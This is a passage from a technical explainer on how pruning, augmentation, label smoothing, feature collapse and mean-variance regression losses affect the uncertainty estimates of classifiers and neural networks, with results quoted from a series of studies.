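Engineers can prune with the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which keeps a split only if it reduces the total log loss by more than a fixed penalty for the added complexity. Fierens, Ramon and colleagues (2005) applied it to trees in *A Comparison of Approaches for Learning Probability Trees*. With two classes and N training examples, the penalty is ½ log₂ N bits. For 200 images that is 3.8 bits, and the split on quality reduces the loss by about 7.5 bits among the 100 images that look like "stop", so BIC keeps it. With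 only 40 images in the same proportions, the split would reduce the loss by about 1.5 bits against a penalty of 2.7, and BIC would remove it. Pruning with a proper score such as log loss still discards information when there is too little data to use it, but it also takes into account how much worse the confidence estimates would become.

If a small group contains no errors, the raw share gives a confidence of 1, and a single later mistake makes the log loss infinite. A group of 90 sharp images has a 40% chance of containing no errors. The usual protection is the *Laplace correction*, which replaces the share k/N with (k + 1)/(N + C), where C is the number of classes. For 90 right out of 90 with two classes, this gives 91/92, or 0.989. The correction is a mild form of shrinkage that keeps the split.

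Some techniques discard image quality whatever score engineers use afterwards. When there are very many variables, engineers often rank each one by its correlation with the class and keep only the highest-ranked. In the two-quality example, image quality matters only in combination with the signal, so it has no correlation with the class and would rank last. Munson and Caruana (2009), in *On Feature Selection, Bias-Variance, and Bagging*, name this as a main weakness of such filters. They also note that several high-ranking entries in a 2003 variable selection competition used only these filters to choose variables.

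### Tests on real data

Evidence that pruning harms probability estimates in practice is mixed. Provost and Domingos compared trees on 25 UCI data sets, each divided 20 times into training and test examples. In the main comparison, where all the trees used the Laplace correction, unpruned trees had a higher AUROC on 13 data sets, pruned trees had a higher one on 9, and the two tied on 3. The average difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. The Laplace correction alone helped much more consistently, raising the AUROC of pruned trees on 21 data sets and lowering it on 2.

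Provost and Domingos suggest that two effects offset each other, because an unpruned tree can follow the true probabilities more closely, but its estimates vary more with fewer examples in each group. Part of the harm from pruning may also not have shown up in their measure, which was the AUROC for ranking examples by the probability of a class, not for separating right answers from wrong ones. In the two-quality example, using image quality raises the class-ranking AUROC only from 0.961 to 0.987, but raises the AUROC for right versus wrong answers from 0.50 to 0.85.

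The clearest case of harm comes from Fierens and colleagues, who tested several pruning methods on 12 data sets. In one of them, with 41,768 examples, only 3.6% were positive:

| Pruning method | AUROC | Groups in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| By error rate | 0.539 | 15 |
| By BIC | 0.724 | 55 |
| None | 0.748 | 1,391 |

Fierens and colleagues think error-based pruning did poorly because positives were rare, which fits the mechanism in the sign example. If nearly every group has a negative majority, most splits leave the predicted class unchanged. Those splits don't reduce the number of errors, so error-based pruning tends to remove them. BIC kept most of the benefit with a tree about one twenty-fifth the size of the unpruned one.

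Across all 12 data sets, though, error-based pruning did almost as well as no pruning. It was significantly better on 3 and worse on 4. BIC did badly on the data sets with 10 or more classes, because its penalty grows with the number of classes and left the trees too small. *A Comparison of Pruning Criteria for Probability Trees* (Fierens, Ramon and colleagues, 2010), a later paper from the same group, found that randomisation tests worked best overall, because they handled rare classes and large numbers of classes best.

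Provost and Domingos had expected the advantage of unpruned trees to grow with the amount of data. On an artificial data set of 25,000 examples, Fierens and colleagues found that unpruned trees did worse than pruned ones, 0.863 against 0.892. Varying the amount of training data in further runs had little effect on how much the unpruned trees overfit.

It is also uncertain how much variance pruning removes. Domingos varied the strength of C4.5's pruning on the same 30 data sets he used for k-nearest neighbour, and found little effect on bias or variance in most cases, except at the extreme setting that removes every split. Limiting tree depth had a clearer effect. Variance rose with depth on 26 of the 30 data sets, as Kläs's argument requires. Yet the deepest trees were the most accurate on 14 of them, so the reduction in variance from limiting depth often didn't outweigh the added bias.

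Munson and Caruana examined variable selection on 19 data sets. On 14, they added variables one at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the squared error of the probabilities, because they considered the error rate too unstable a guide. On the other five, which had many more variables, they added them in order of their correlation with the class. As the number of variables grew, bias generally fell and the variance of single trees rose. On one set of medical data, a single tree did best with 5 to 10 of the 63 variables. Munson and Caruana conclude that a discarded variable may well be informative but add more variance than its information is worth. Since the squared error of probabilities is a proper score, Kläs's second step can't be only a side effect of judging models by accuracy. But dropping variables improved single trees on only 6 of the 19 data sets.

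Methods that improve a model's probability estimates don't necessarily reduce its accuracy. Chu, Ma and colleagues compared six such methods in *A comparative analysis of methods for probability estimation tree*, using UCI data and data on liver disease. The methods beat ordinary decision trees on accuracy as well as on AUROC and a measure based on log loss.

Engineers can also reduce variance without discarding anything. *Bagging* trains many models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions, so the quirks of any one sample partly cancel out. In Provost and Domingos's tests, bagging raised the average AUROC of pruned trees by 0.073, with gains on 24 of the 25 data sets and a tie on the other. Average accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points. With bagging, pruning made little difference.

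Bagging also changed which variables were worth keeping. On the medical data, a single tree did best with at most 10 variables, while bagged trees continued to improve up to about 50. Munson and Caruana then corrupted some variables in an artificial data set by shuffling a fraction of their values among the examples. Bagged trees still got useful information from these variables when as many as 80% of the values were wrong, whereas single trees lost the benefit at a much lower percentage.

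## What does neural network training do to signs of a poor input?

Neural networks usually train on log loss, which rewards keeping the information about image quality that error-based pruning removes from a decision tree. But log loss, like any proper scoring rule, favours the true probabilities only on average over the images and labels that the network receives, and only if the network can fit them all equally well. Real training departs from these conditions. A network learns from a finite set of images, which it may partly memorise. Before training, engineers also resize, crop or blur the images, and sometimes replace the labels with less certain ones.

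### Resizing

Image classifiers usually take inputs of a fixed size. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, trained networks to sort photographs of household and medical waste. Most of the photographs were 2,992 or 3,456 pixels on each side, and the smallest were just over 500 pixels on their shorter side. The team resized them all to 256 pixels on the shorter side and trained on crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so the networks were not given the number of pixels in the original photograph.

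How much this matters depends on whether resizing shrinks or enlarges the image. A 3,456-pixel photograph and a 513-pixel one contain similar amounts of detail after being shrunk to 256 pixels. A classifier should be about equally accurate on both, so the original size is little help in predicting errors. But enlarging a distant traffic sign from 20 pixels wide to 224 adds no detail. The result looks smooth and lacks fine edges, which a network can learn to detect.

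Resizing an image removes its original pixel count but often leaves visible traces of low resolution. A network that relies on these traces may confuse a small sign that was enlarged with a large one that was out of focus. An uncertainty estimator outside the model can avoid this by using the original pixel count.

### Cropped and blurred copies

Most training also uses *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images. The copies normally keep a *hard label*, meaning that a "stop" sign is still labeled 100% "stop" no matter how much of it a crop removes. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* that a network may then learn to be confident about images that have lost the information needed to classify them.

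Hard labels don't have this effect on their own. Suppose the engineers blur some training images until the signal matches the true sign only 70% of the time. Of the blurred images that look like "stop", 70% have the label "stop" and 30% have the label "no entry". The prediction for "stop" with the lowest log loss is therefore 0.70, even though each label is certain.

Training on blurred copies can increase the benefit of learning to track image quality. If 1% of natural images have low resolution, tracking quality reduces the log loss by only 0.007 nats per image. If the engineers blur half of the training images, the reduction is 0.098 nats. This would help with Kläs's concern that the most harmful quality problems may be rare in the training data, provided that artificial blur affects accuracy in the same way as natural blur.

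Memorisation can make a network overconfident on blurred images. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, point out that modern networks can memorise even large data sets. A network that has memorised its training photographs may recognise blurred copies from their backgrounds, and so classify nearly all of them correctly. Blur then has no connection with error in the training set, and the network gets the lowest loss by giving a confidence close to 1. On new blurred images, it may be right only 70% of the time.

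Augmenting the training data with blurred images can teach a network how much blur reduces accuracy if the network makes mistakes on those images about as often as it does on new blurred images. Otherwise, it can learn to ignore blur.

### Softer labels for degraded images

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent overconfidence by lowering the certainty of the label as the crop removes more of the image. If v is the visible share of the image, the label gives the true class a probability of

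p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k,

where p_min is the probability of guessing the class by chance and k sets the shape of the curve. They chose k = 2, which roughly follows a study of human vision. People in that study recognised objects well until about half of the object was hidden, after which their accuracy fell quickly. With 100 classes, an image that is 77% visible gets a label of 0.95, one that is half visible gets 0.75, and a blank one gets 0.01.

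Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in 100 classes. Ordinary crops, which shift the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction, gave an error rate of 20.8%. Allowing shifts of up to 16 pixels with hard labels raised the error rate by 2.2 percentage points. Large shifts with softer labels, and with less weight on heavily cropped images, lowered it to 18.3%. They also report that their method more than halved expected calibration error when they combined it with TrivialAugment, which alters each image in one of 14 ways, chosen at random.

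Softer labels can also overcorrect. Suppose the engineers label each blurred sign 0.70 for the true class and 0.30 for the other. A network that hasn't memorised the images already gets the signal wrong 30% of the time, so the best prediction for the sign that the signal indicates is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Training with the soft label counts the same uncertainty twice, once in the signal and once in the label. It produces the right confidence of 0.70 only if the network has memorised the training images and would otherwise be certain.

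*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar double correction in *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks or several versions of one network. The ensembles were trained with Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends two images and their labels. For example, a mixture of 60% "stop" and 40% "no entry" gets those percentages as its label. Mixup improved the accuracy of all three types of ensemble tested but made their calibration worse, because Mixup and averaging both lower confidence and together they lowered it too far. Label smoothing caused the same problem, but AugMix, which alters images without softening the labels, did not.

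The table shows the results for one type of ensemble on CIFAR-100. The corrupted images had defects such as noise and blur, at several levels of severity.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean images | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 83.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and Mixup | 83.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| AugMix and adjusted Mixup | 83.7% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

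Mixup made calibration worse on clean images but better on corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues explain that mixup lowers networks' confidence in general. This helps on corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, but makes them underconfident on clean images.

Their adjusted version of Mixup blends examples only from classes on which the ensemble is overconfident, and rechecks for overconfidence after every pass through the training data. They suggest that engineers could group examples by something other than class, such as age or gender. Engineers could also group them by image quality, which would address this problem more directly.

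Combining ensembles with augmentation isn't always harmful. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports better accuracy and calibration when each network in the ensemble trains with a different kind of augmentation and some unaltered images.

The gains from matching labels to image damage can also disappear. Siedel and colleagues extended the method from crops to other alterations. It helped when they used only one kind, such as erasing part of the image, and it helped more as the erased area grew. With all 14 kinds in TrivialAugment, it no longer helped. On CIFAR-100, with the formula from Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.7%, and accuracy on corrupted images fell from 62.6% to 60.0%.

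It is hard to decide how much certainty each alteration should remove. For rotated images, Siedel and colleagues compared curves based on human vision, a network's own accuracy and measures of image similarity, and the curves differed widely. Labels based on the network's own accuracy did no better in their tests, although that accuracy seems the most relevant basis for its confidence.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on blurred copies with hard labels. A direct test would train one network with such copies and one without, then compare how well each network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on a mix of sharp and blurred images.

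### Training after the answers are right

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of that time were typically more confident than they were accurate. It also found that, late in training, the log loss on test images could rise while the error rate was still falling. This can happen even though log loss favours true probabilities, because the network is tested on different images from those it was trained on.

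A network gives each class a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap d between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 3 between the two class scores gives a confidence of 0.953, and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. If the network already classifies every training image correctly, increasing the gap from 3 to 6 reduces the training loss from 0.049 to 0.002 nats per image without changing any answer. On new images, where the network is right 96.1% of the time, the same change raises the loss from 0.166 to 0.236. Training with log loss keeps increasing the network's confidence because the training set no longer contains mistakes, on which greater confidence would raise the loss.

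In this example, temperature scaling would fix the problem by dividing every logit by two. But once the network gets every training image right, it makes no more errors on low-resolution training images than on sharp ones, so tracking quality no longer lowers the training loss by 0.053 nats. Kläs treats optimism about memorised data as a separate problem from discarded information, but in a neural network memorisation can contribute to both.

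The network may still have learned the connection between image quality and error earlier in training, when it made more mistakes, and it won't necessarily lose that connection later. But recalibrating the network on ordinary images doesn't reliably correct its uncertainty estimates for poor ones. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefits of temperature scaling did not extend to data that differed from the training data.

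### Why label smoothing harms the ranking

*Label smoothing* also reduces the certainty of labels, but by the same amount regardless of image quality. With strength α and K classes, each label gives the true class a probability of 1 − α + α/K and every other class α/K. For two signs (K = 2) and α = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) investigated why label smoothing makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In principle it shouldn't, because a network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would still be more confident about sharp signs than low-resolution ones. Its confidence would drop from 0.99 to 0.941 for sharp signs and from 0.70 to 0.68 for low-resolution signs.

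Their explanation is that networks don't fit all images equally well. During training, each logit moves by an amount that depends on the difference between the predicted probability and the target. Let π be the network's confidence in its answer and p the true probability that the answer is right. On average, the downward push on the answer's logit is

without smoothing: π − p

with smoothing: π − [(1 − α)p + α/K].

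Smoothing therefore adds a downward push on confidence of α(p − 1/K), which is stronger for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose that, partway through training, the network gives a sharp sign and a low-resolution sign the same confidence of 0.95, but the true probabilities that its answers are right are 0.99 and 0.70. With α = 0.1, the push is 0.049 for the sharp sign and 0.020 for the low-resolution one.

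The size of the effect is harder to explain this way. Without smoothing, training pushes the sharp sign's logit up by 0.04 and the low-resolution sign's logit down by 0.25, a difference of 0.29. With smoothing, both logits go down, by 0.009 and 0.27 respectively, a difference of 0.261. Training still separates the two logits in the right direction, and smoothing slows this by only about 10%. Xia and colleagues call the explanation a potential one.

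The damage in their experiments was much larger than 10%. They trained networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly when the networks answered every time, but raised it when they could abstain on uncertain inputs. To keep the error rate on ImageNet to 1%, the networks with smoothing had to abstain on almost every image. In one street scene, networks with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the one with smoothing was extremely confident in this mistake and the other was much less so.

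Xia and colleagues then mixed the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects. The networks had not trained on the sketches. Each network had to classify only the 10% of images on which it was most confident, or about 9,100 images.

| Smoothing strength (α) | Photographs answered | Error rate | Sketches answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
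| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

More smoothing led the networks to answer more sketches and get a larger share of them wrong. Sketches are unfamiliar images, so the result doesn't directly show what smoothing does to a blurred photograph of a familiar object. The argument about logits should apply to both kinds of image, because it requires only that the network fit some images worse than others.

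*Logit normalisation*, proposed by Cattelan and Silva, can repair the confidence ranking without retraining. It divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. Xia and colleagues later found that, in networks trained with smoothing, wrong answers tended to have a higher top logit than right answers with the same softmax confidence. Softmax discards this difference because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Among answers with the same softmax confidence, logit normalisation gives a lower score to those with a higher top logit, so the wrong answers tend to move down the ranking.

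The repair greatly improved selective prediction for the smoothed networks and made little difference to the others. The logits therefore still contained the useful information, and only the last step had removed it. The repair needs held-out data to set the measure of size, and it produces a score for ranking answers, which engineers would still have to convert into a probability.

### Feature collapse

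Training can also remove information much earlier in the network. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple problem with two input variables, x₁ and x₂. The class depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a small chance that noise flips the label. A network can therefore ignore x₂ without losing accuracy.

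Suppose the network receives an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000, when x₂ was rarely more than 2 or 3 in training. Nothing in the training data shows whether this unusual value matters. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it.

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives clearly different inputs nearly the same internal features. Measuring the network's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks to distinguish two crescent-shaped classes. Both were about 99% accurate, but one produced strongly overlapping features for the two classes, while the other kept their features separate.

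In the problem with x₁ and x₂, the value of x₂ affects neither the class nor the chance of a flipped label, so keeping information about it doesn't lower even the log loss. In the traffic-sign example, image quality does affect the chance of error, so keeping information about it can lower the log loss. The x₁ and x₂ problem is therefore a good account of how a network can miss unfamiliar inputs, but a weaker account of how it might discard information about blur.

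### Forcing the network to keep differences

One way to prevent collapse is to require that distances between features roughly match distances between inputs. For any two inputs a and b with features h(a) and h(b), the constraint is

L₁ × ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖a − b‖,

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper limit makes the network *smooth*, so that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the features. The lower limit makes it *sensitive*, so that different inputs don't end up with the same features. The upper limit alone would not prevent collapse, because a network that gave every image identical features would satisfy it.

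van Amersfoort and colleagues applied this idea to a network that learns a central point for each class and treats an image as uncertain if its features are far from all of them. During training, they penalised the network if its output changed either too much or too little in response to changes in the input. They tested whether it could distinguish CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes on which it had trained, from photographs of house numbers, which it had not seen.

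| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| Distance-based, no penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| Distance-based, two-sided penalty | 93.2% | 0.927 |

The penalty improved detection considerably compared with the same design without it, but lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Compared with the ordinary network, accuracy was again about 1 percentage point lower, but detection improved by only 0.021. The drop in accuracy makes sense because the penalty forces the network to represent changes that may be irrelevant to the class.

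More sensitivity didn't always improve detection. For a network trained to recognise clothing, a weak penalty raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.948 to 0.955 and left accuracy at 92.4%. The strongest penalty reduced the AUROC to 0.934 and accuracy to 91.9%.

It isn't clear why the penalty works. The penalty encourages the network's output to respond to some change in the input, but the network could still ignore all other kinds. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation speculative.

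Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* that constraints against feature collapse can worsen the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar data and classifying it accurately. Franchi and colleagues note that a penalty on the network's sensitivity can make training slow and unstable. They add that *spectral normalisation*, another common method, which rescales the weights of each layer, is more stable but requires a fixed input size.

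Franchi and colleagues also question whether distance in pixels is worth preserving, since most images in very high-dimensional spaces are about equally far apart. Changing the background behind a traffic sign can alter the pixels much more than a mild blur does, even though the blur is a better sign of the risk of error. A constraint based on pixel distance cannot prioritize the blur.

### Reading an earlier layer

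Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, left the trained network unchanged and looked for an earlier layer where collapse had not yet happened. They measured two things at each layer:

- *Remaining variety* is the variance of the features within classes, divided by their total variance. A value near zero means that all images of a class have almost the same features.
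- *Accuracy* is how often the layer's features are closest to the average for the right class.

They chose the most accurate layer whose remaining variety was above 0.2. They then compressed that layer's features and fitted a new output model to them. This model produced both the answer and the uncertainty estimate.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%, but it also cut log loss from 0.150 to 0.136 and expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005. Retraining the network with spectral normalisation did not produce similar gains, with a log loss of 0.153 and a calibration error of 0.022. Jimenez and Katzfuss changed the output model as well as the layer, so part of the improvement may come from the new output model.

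They also tested unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs separately. They trained networks on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then measured how well each network could distinguish digits from pictures of clothing, and clear digits from ambiguous ones.

| Network | AUROC, digits or clothing | AUROC, clear or ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
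| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Reading an earlier layer helped VGG-16, an older network design, to detect clothing. But both ordinary networks were better at recognising ambiguous digits than the versions meant to avoid collapse. Low-resolution signs are more like ambiguous digits than like clothing, because both the signs and the digits leave more than one familiar answer plausible. So the networks' own outputs contained good information about this kind of uncertainty, as the log loss argument predicts.

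An ambiguous digit is a different kind of poor input from a blurred photograph. Even if a layer's features still vary widely between images, they may reflect differences in background or colour but not in image quality. To find out where a network loses information about blur, engineers could add known amounts of blur to test images and measure how accurately each layer's features predict the amount.

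### When quality is a false clue

Making a network sensitive to image quality is not always desirable, because quality can be accidentally related to the class. Suppose every low-resolution image in the training set shows a "no entry" sign, because someone photographed those signs in one district with an old camera. The network can get a perfect score on these images by answering "no entry" whenever the resolution is low. This lowers the log loss as much as using a genuine clue would.

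In use, where both signs are equally common at low resolution, the network would be almost certain of its answers on low-resolution images but right on only half of them. If it followed the signal instead, it would be right on 70% of them, and its overall accuracy would be 96.1% rather than 94.1%. Training the network to ignore image quality would make both its answers and its confidence more accurate.

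Jahan and colleagues checked for this problem in their waste images. One of their 23 classes, the peel of a citrus fruit called malta, contained only small, low-resolution files. They either heavily compressed test images from all the classes or shrank them to 96 pixels and enlarged them again. If the networks had learned that poor quality meant malta peel, they should have mistaken degraded images of other items for it. One network never made this mistake, and the other made it for only four images. The degradation lowered the networks' average scores across the classes by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

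This is reassuring, but the test may have been easy to pass. Even the malta peel files were more than 500 pixels wide, and the team shrank every image to 256 pixels before training. This probably removed most of the difference in resolution, and may have kept the networks from learning the false clue. The artificially degraded images were also much coarser than any of the malta peel files, so the networks could have learned a subtler sign of quality without reacting to the degraded images.

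The test also checked only whether poor quality was enough to produce the answer "malta peel", not whether the networks needed poor quality to recognise a malta peel. On photographs from another city, the two networks identified only 17% of the malta peels, while two other networks identified all of them. Jahan and colleagues suggest the peels may look different in the two collections, but they did not test this.

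Engineers can weaken a false clue without removing information about input quality. In the traffic-sign example, they could add blurred copies of "stop" signs until the two signs were equally common among the low-resolution training images. Low resolution would then no longer indicate either sign. Unless the network had memorised those images, it would still make more mistakes on them, so training would still favour lower confidence on them.

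## What happens when one network is trained for both answers and uncertainty?

One of the two remedies Kläs names is to train a single model for several objectives. In principle, log loss already rewards classifiers for both good answers and good uncertainty estimates. But a network that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a traffic sign, usually trains on squared error, which doesn't account for uncertainty. To get an uncertainty estimate from it, engineers have to add a second output and a loss that covers both outputs, which can make the answers worse.

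### A mean and a variance

The standard method, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, gives the network two outputs for each input. One is a mean μ, which is the answer, and the other is a variance σ², which is the uncertainty estimate. (This variance is the expected spread of the true value around the answer, not the estimation variance in Kläs's argument.) With y for the true value, the loss for one example is

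L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

leaving out a constant. The second term penalises errors, but less so if the network predicted a large variance. The first term penalises large variances, so the network can't simply predict one every time. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. This is log loss for a bell curve, so a network that minimised it perfectly would learn the true mean and the true variance.

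Training adjusts the two outputs according to their gradients:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The gradient for the mean is divided by the predicted variance. Suppose the network's distance estimates for two signs are each wrong by 10 metres, and it predicted a variance of 1 for the first and 100 for the second. The gradient is 10 for the first sign and 0.1 for the second, so the same error has a hundredth of the effect.

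Suppose two measurements of the same distance have variances of 1 and 100. Their plain average has a variance of about 25, while an average that weights each by the inverse of its variance has a variance of 0.99. If the second measurement really is that uncertain, training should likewise give it less weight. Error bars helped the networks of Rodrigues and colleagues for the same reason.

A large error may mean either that the data are noisy or that the network hasn't learned the case yet, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. If a distance estimate is off by 10 metres and the predicted variance is 1, the loss is 50. Raising the variance to 100 reduces the loss to 2.8 without improving the estimate. Reducing the error to 1 metre, with the variance still at 1, would bring the loss down to 0.5, so raising the variance alone achieves about 95% of that reduction. It also cuts the gradient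 on the predicted mean to a hundredth of its size, so the network can assign a hard case a high variance and never learn it.

### Hard cases that the network never learns

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen even on a very easy problem, fitting a sine curve with a height of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). A network trained with squared error fitted the curve as well as possible after 100,000 updates. A network trained with the loss above still had part of the curve wrong after 10 million. Changing the network's design or the training method generally didn't help.

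The network first fitted roughly a straight line and predicted a variance that matched its errors. Because the errors above and below the line balanced, little pushed the network away from it. Where the network began to follow the curve, the predicted variance shrank and those points gained influence. If the variance matches the squared error, the pull on the mean is the error divided by its square, so an error of 10 pulls a tenth as hard as an error of 1, whereas it would pull ten times as hard in training on squared error alone. Late in training, points in the badly fitted region had about a hundredth of the influence they would have had under equal weighting.

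The points a network neglects may be the ones that matter most. In one of the team's tests, networks predicted how an object would move when a simulated agent acted on it. The network with the standard loss fitted easy cases very accurately but effectively ignored some others, which were the most important because they involved non-trivial physical interactions.

As a repair, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β), which training treats as a fixed number. The gradient for the mean becomes

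(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β).

Setting β to 0 gives the standard loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At β = 0.5, a variance of 100 divides the mean's gradient by 10, instead of by 100 as in the standard loss.

The table shows results for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) multiplied by 1,000. Log-likelihood measures how probable the true outcomes were under the network's predictions, so higher is better. The last loss in the table replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance.

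| Loss | Error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.03 | – |
| Standard mean and variance | 1.63 | 18.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.96 | 24.7 |
| β = 1 | 1.02 | 21.3 |
| Student's t | 1.17 | 30.4 |

Adding a variance output with the standard loss raised the error by more than half. With β = 0.5, the error was slightly lower than with squared error. Student's t had the best log-likelihood but a higher error, so choosing a loss still meant choosing between better answers and better uncertainty estimates.

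The trade-off remained on other data. Networks trained with squared error were the most accurate, or statistically tied for most accurate, on all 12 UCI data sets, compared with 7 for β = 0.5 and 5 for the standard loss. When networks estimated depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the error from 0.385 to 0.379, close to the 0.378 of squared error, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.5 to −7.5. Seitzer and colleagues say that the right setting depends on whether the uncertain cases are noise or hard cases that the network needs to get right.

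### Protecting the answer completely

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. They call a network *faithful* if adding a variance output doesn't make its answers less accurate than those of the same network without one. Their network has a shared backbone and two small output modules, one for the mean and one for the variance. They made two changes to training:

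1. They multiply the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division and leaves the gradient of squared error.
2. They block the variance module's gradient before it reaches the backbone.

The backbone and the mean module then receive exactly the same updates as they would without the variance module. With the same random seed, the network's answers at every step of training are the same with or without the variance module.

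Both changes are necessary. The table gives the RMSE on two UCI data sets, divided by the standard deviation of the target values.

| Training method | "Naval" data | "Yacht" data |
|---|---|---|
| No variance output | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Standard mean and variance | 0.533 | 0.657 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| β = 1 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| First change only | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| Second change only | 0.581 | 0.454 |
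| Both changes | 0.025 | 0.023 |

The first change and β = 1 give the mean the same gradient, and both let the variance module influence the backbone, but the strength of that influence differs. When the predicted variance is 0.001, the variance gradient is 1,000 times smaller with β = 1 than with the first change, which probably explains why β = 1 did so much less damage.

Comparing the first change alone with both changes isolates the effect of letting the uncertainty objective shape the backbone. This made the answers less accurate on all 11 data sets in the study, but reduced calibration error on 9 of them. Log-likelihood, which depends on the size of the errors as well as calibration, was better on 7 of the 11 when the backbone was protected from the uncertainty objective. Accuracy and calibration did conflict, then, but protecting the backbone usually gave better predictions overall.

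Stirn and colleagues report that their method had the best or tied for the best calibration on 8 of the 11 data sets. That count excludes any network whose answers were significantly less accurate than those of the network without a variance output. In a direct comparison, their method had a lower calibration error than the standard loss on 6 data sets and a higher error on 5.

Another of their tests resembles the problem of rare poor images. They trained networks on 500 points, two of which lay far from all the others. The network with the standard loss quickly fitted most of the points but made a large error on one of the isolated ones. It then raised its predicted variance there and never learned that point. A network without a variance output learned both isolated points.

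Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also limits their network, which can never give better answers than one without a variance output. Training with β = 0.5 sometimes did give better answers. On one data set about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, it reduced the error from 0.279 to 0.272. The variance module also has to rely on features that the backbone learned only to predict the mean, and these may lack signs of a poor input.

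### Later work on regression

*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for data in which some target values are rare, and calls the result "optimization laziness". *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) gives some theoretical support for β = 1. For a single bell curve, that setting is equivalent to scaling each training step by how much it changes the predicted curve, rather than by how much it changes μ and σ². *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, compares a newer method with both the β loss and the faithful method.

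Two papers report that predicting the spread can improve the answer. *Halo* (2026) presents evidence from time-series forecasting that a network makes better point forecasts when it also learns how variable each value is. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), on particle physics, found that the standard mean-and-variance loss outperformed squared error. It also found that a reformulated loss that controls the variance more strictly could reduce accuracy on noise-free data. These results are compatible with the failure on the sine curve, because giving less weight to examples the network treats as noisy helps if they really are noisy, but does harm if the network just hasn't learned them yet.

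Correcting the mean's gradient doesn't solve the problem caused by memorisation. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) points out that a large network can fit every training value exactly, including the noise. As the training errors approach zero, the gradient for the variance approaches 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so training keeps reducing the predicted variance, and does so faster as the variance shrinks. The paper proposes fitting the variance on held-out data, using the internal features of a network that has already learned the mean.

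### A classifier that predicts its own loss

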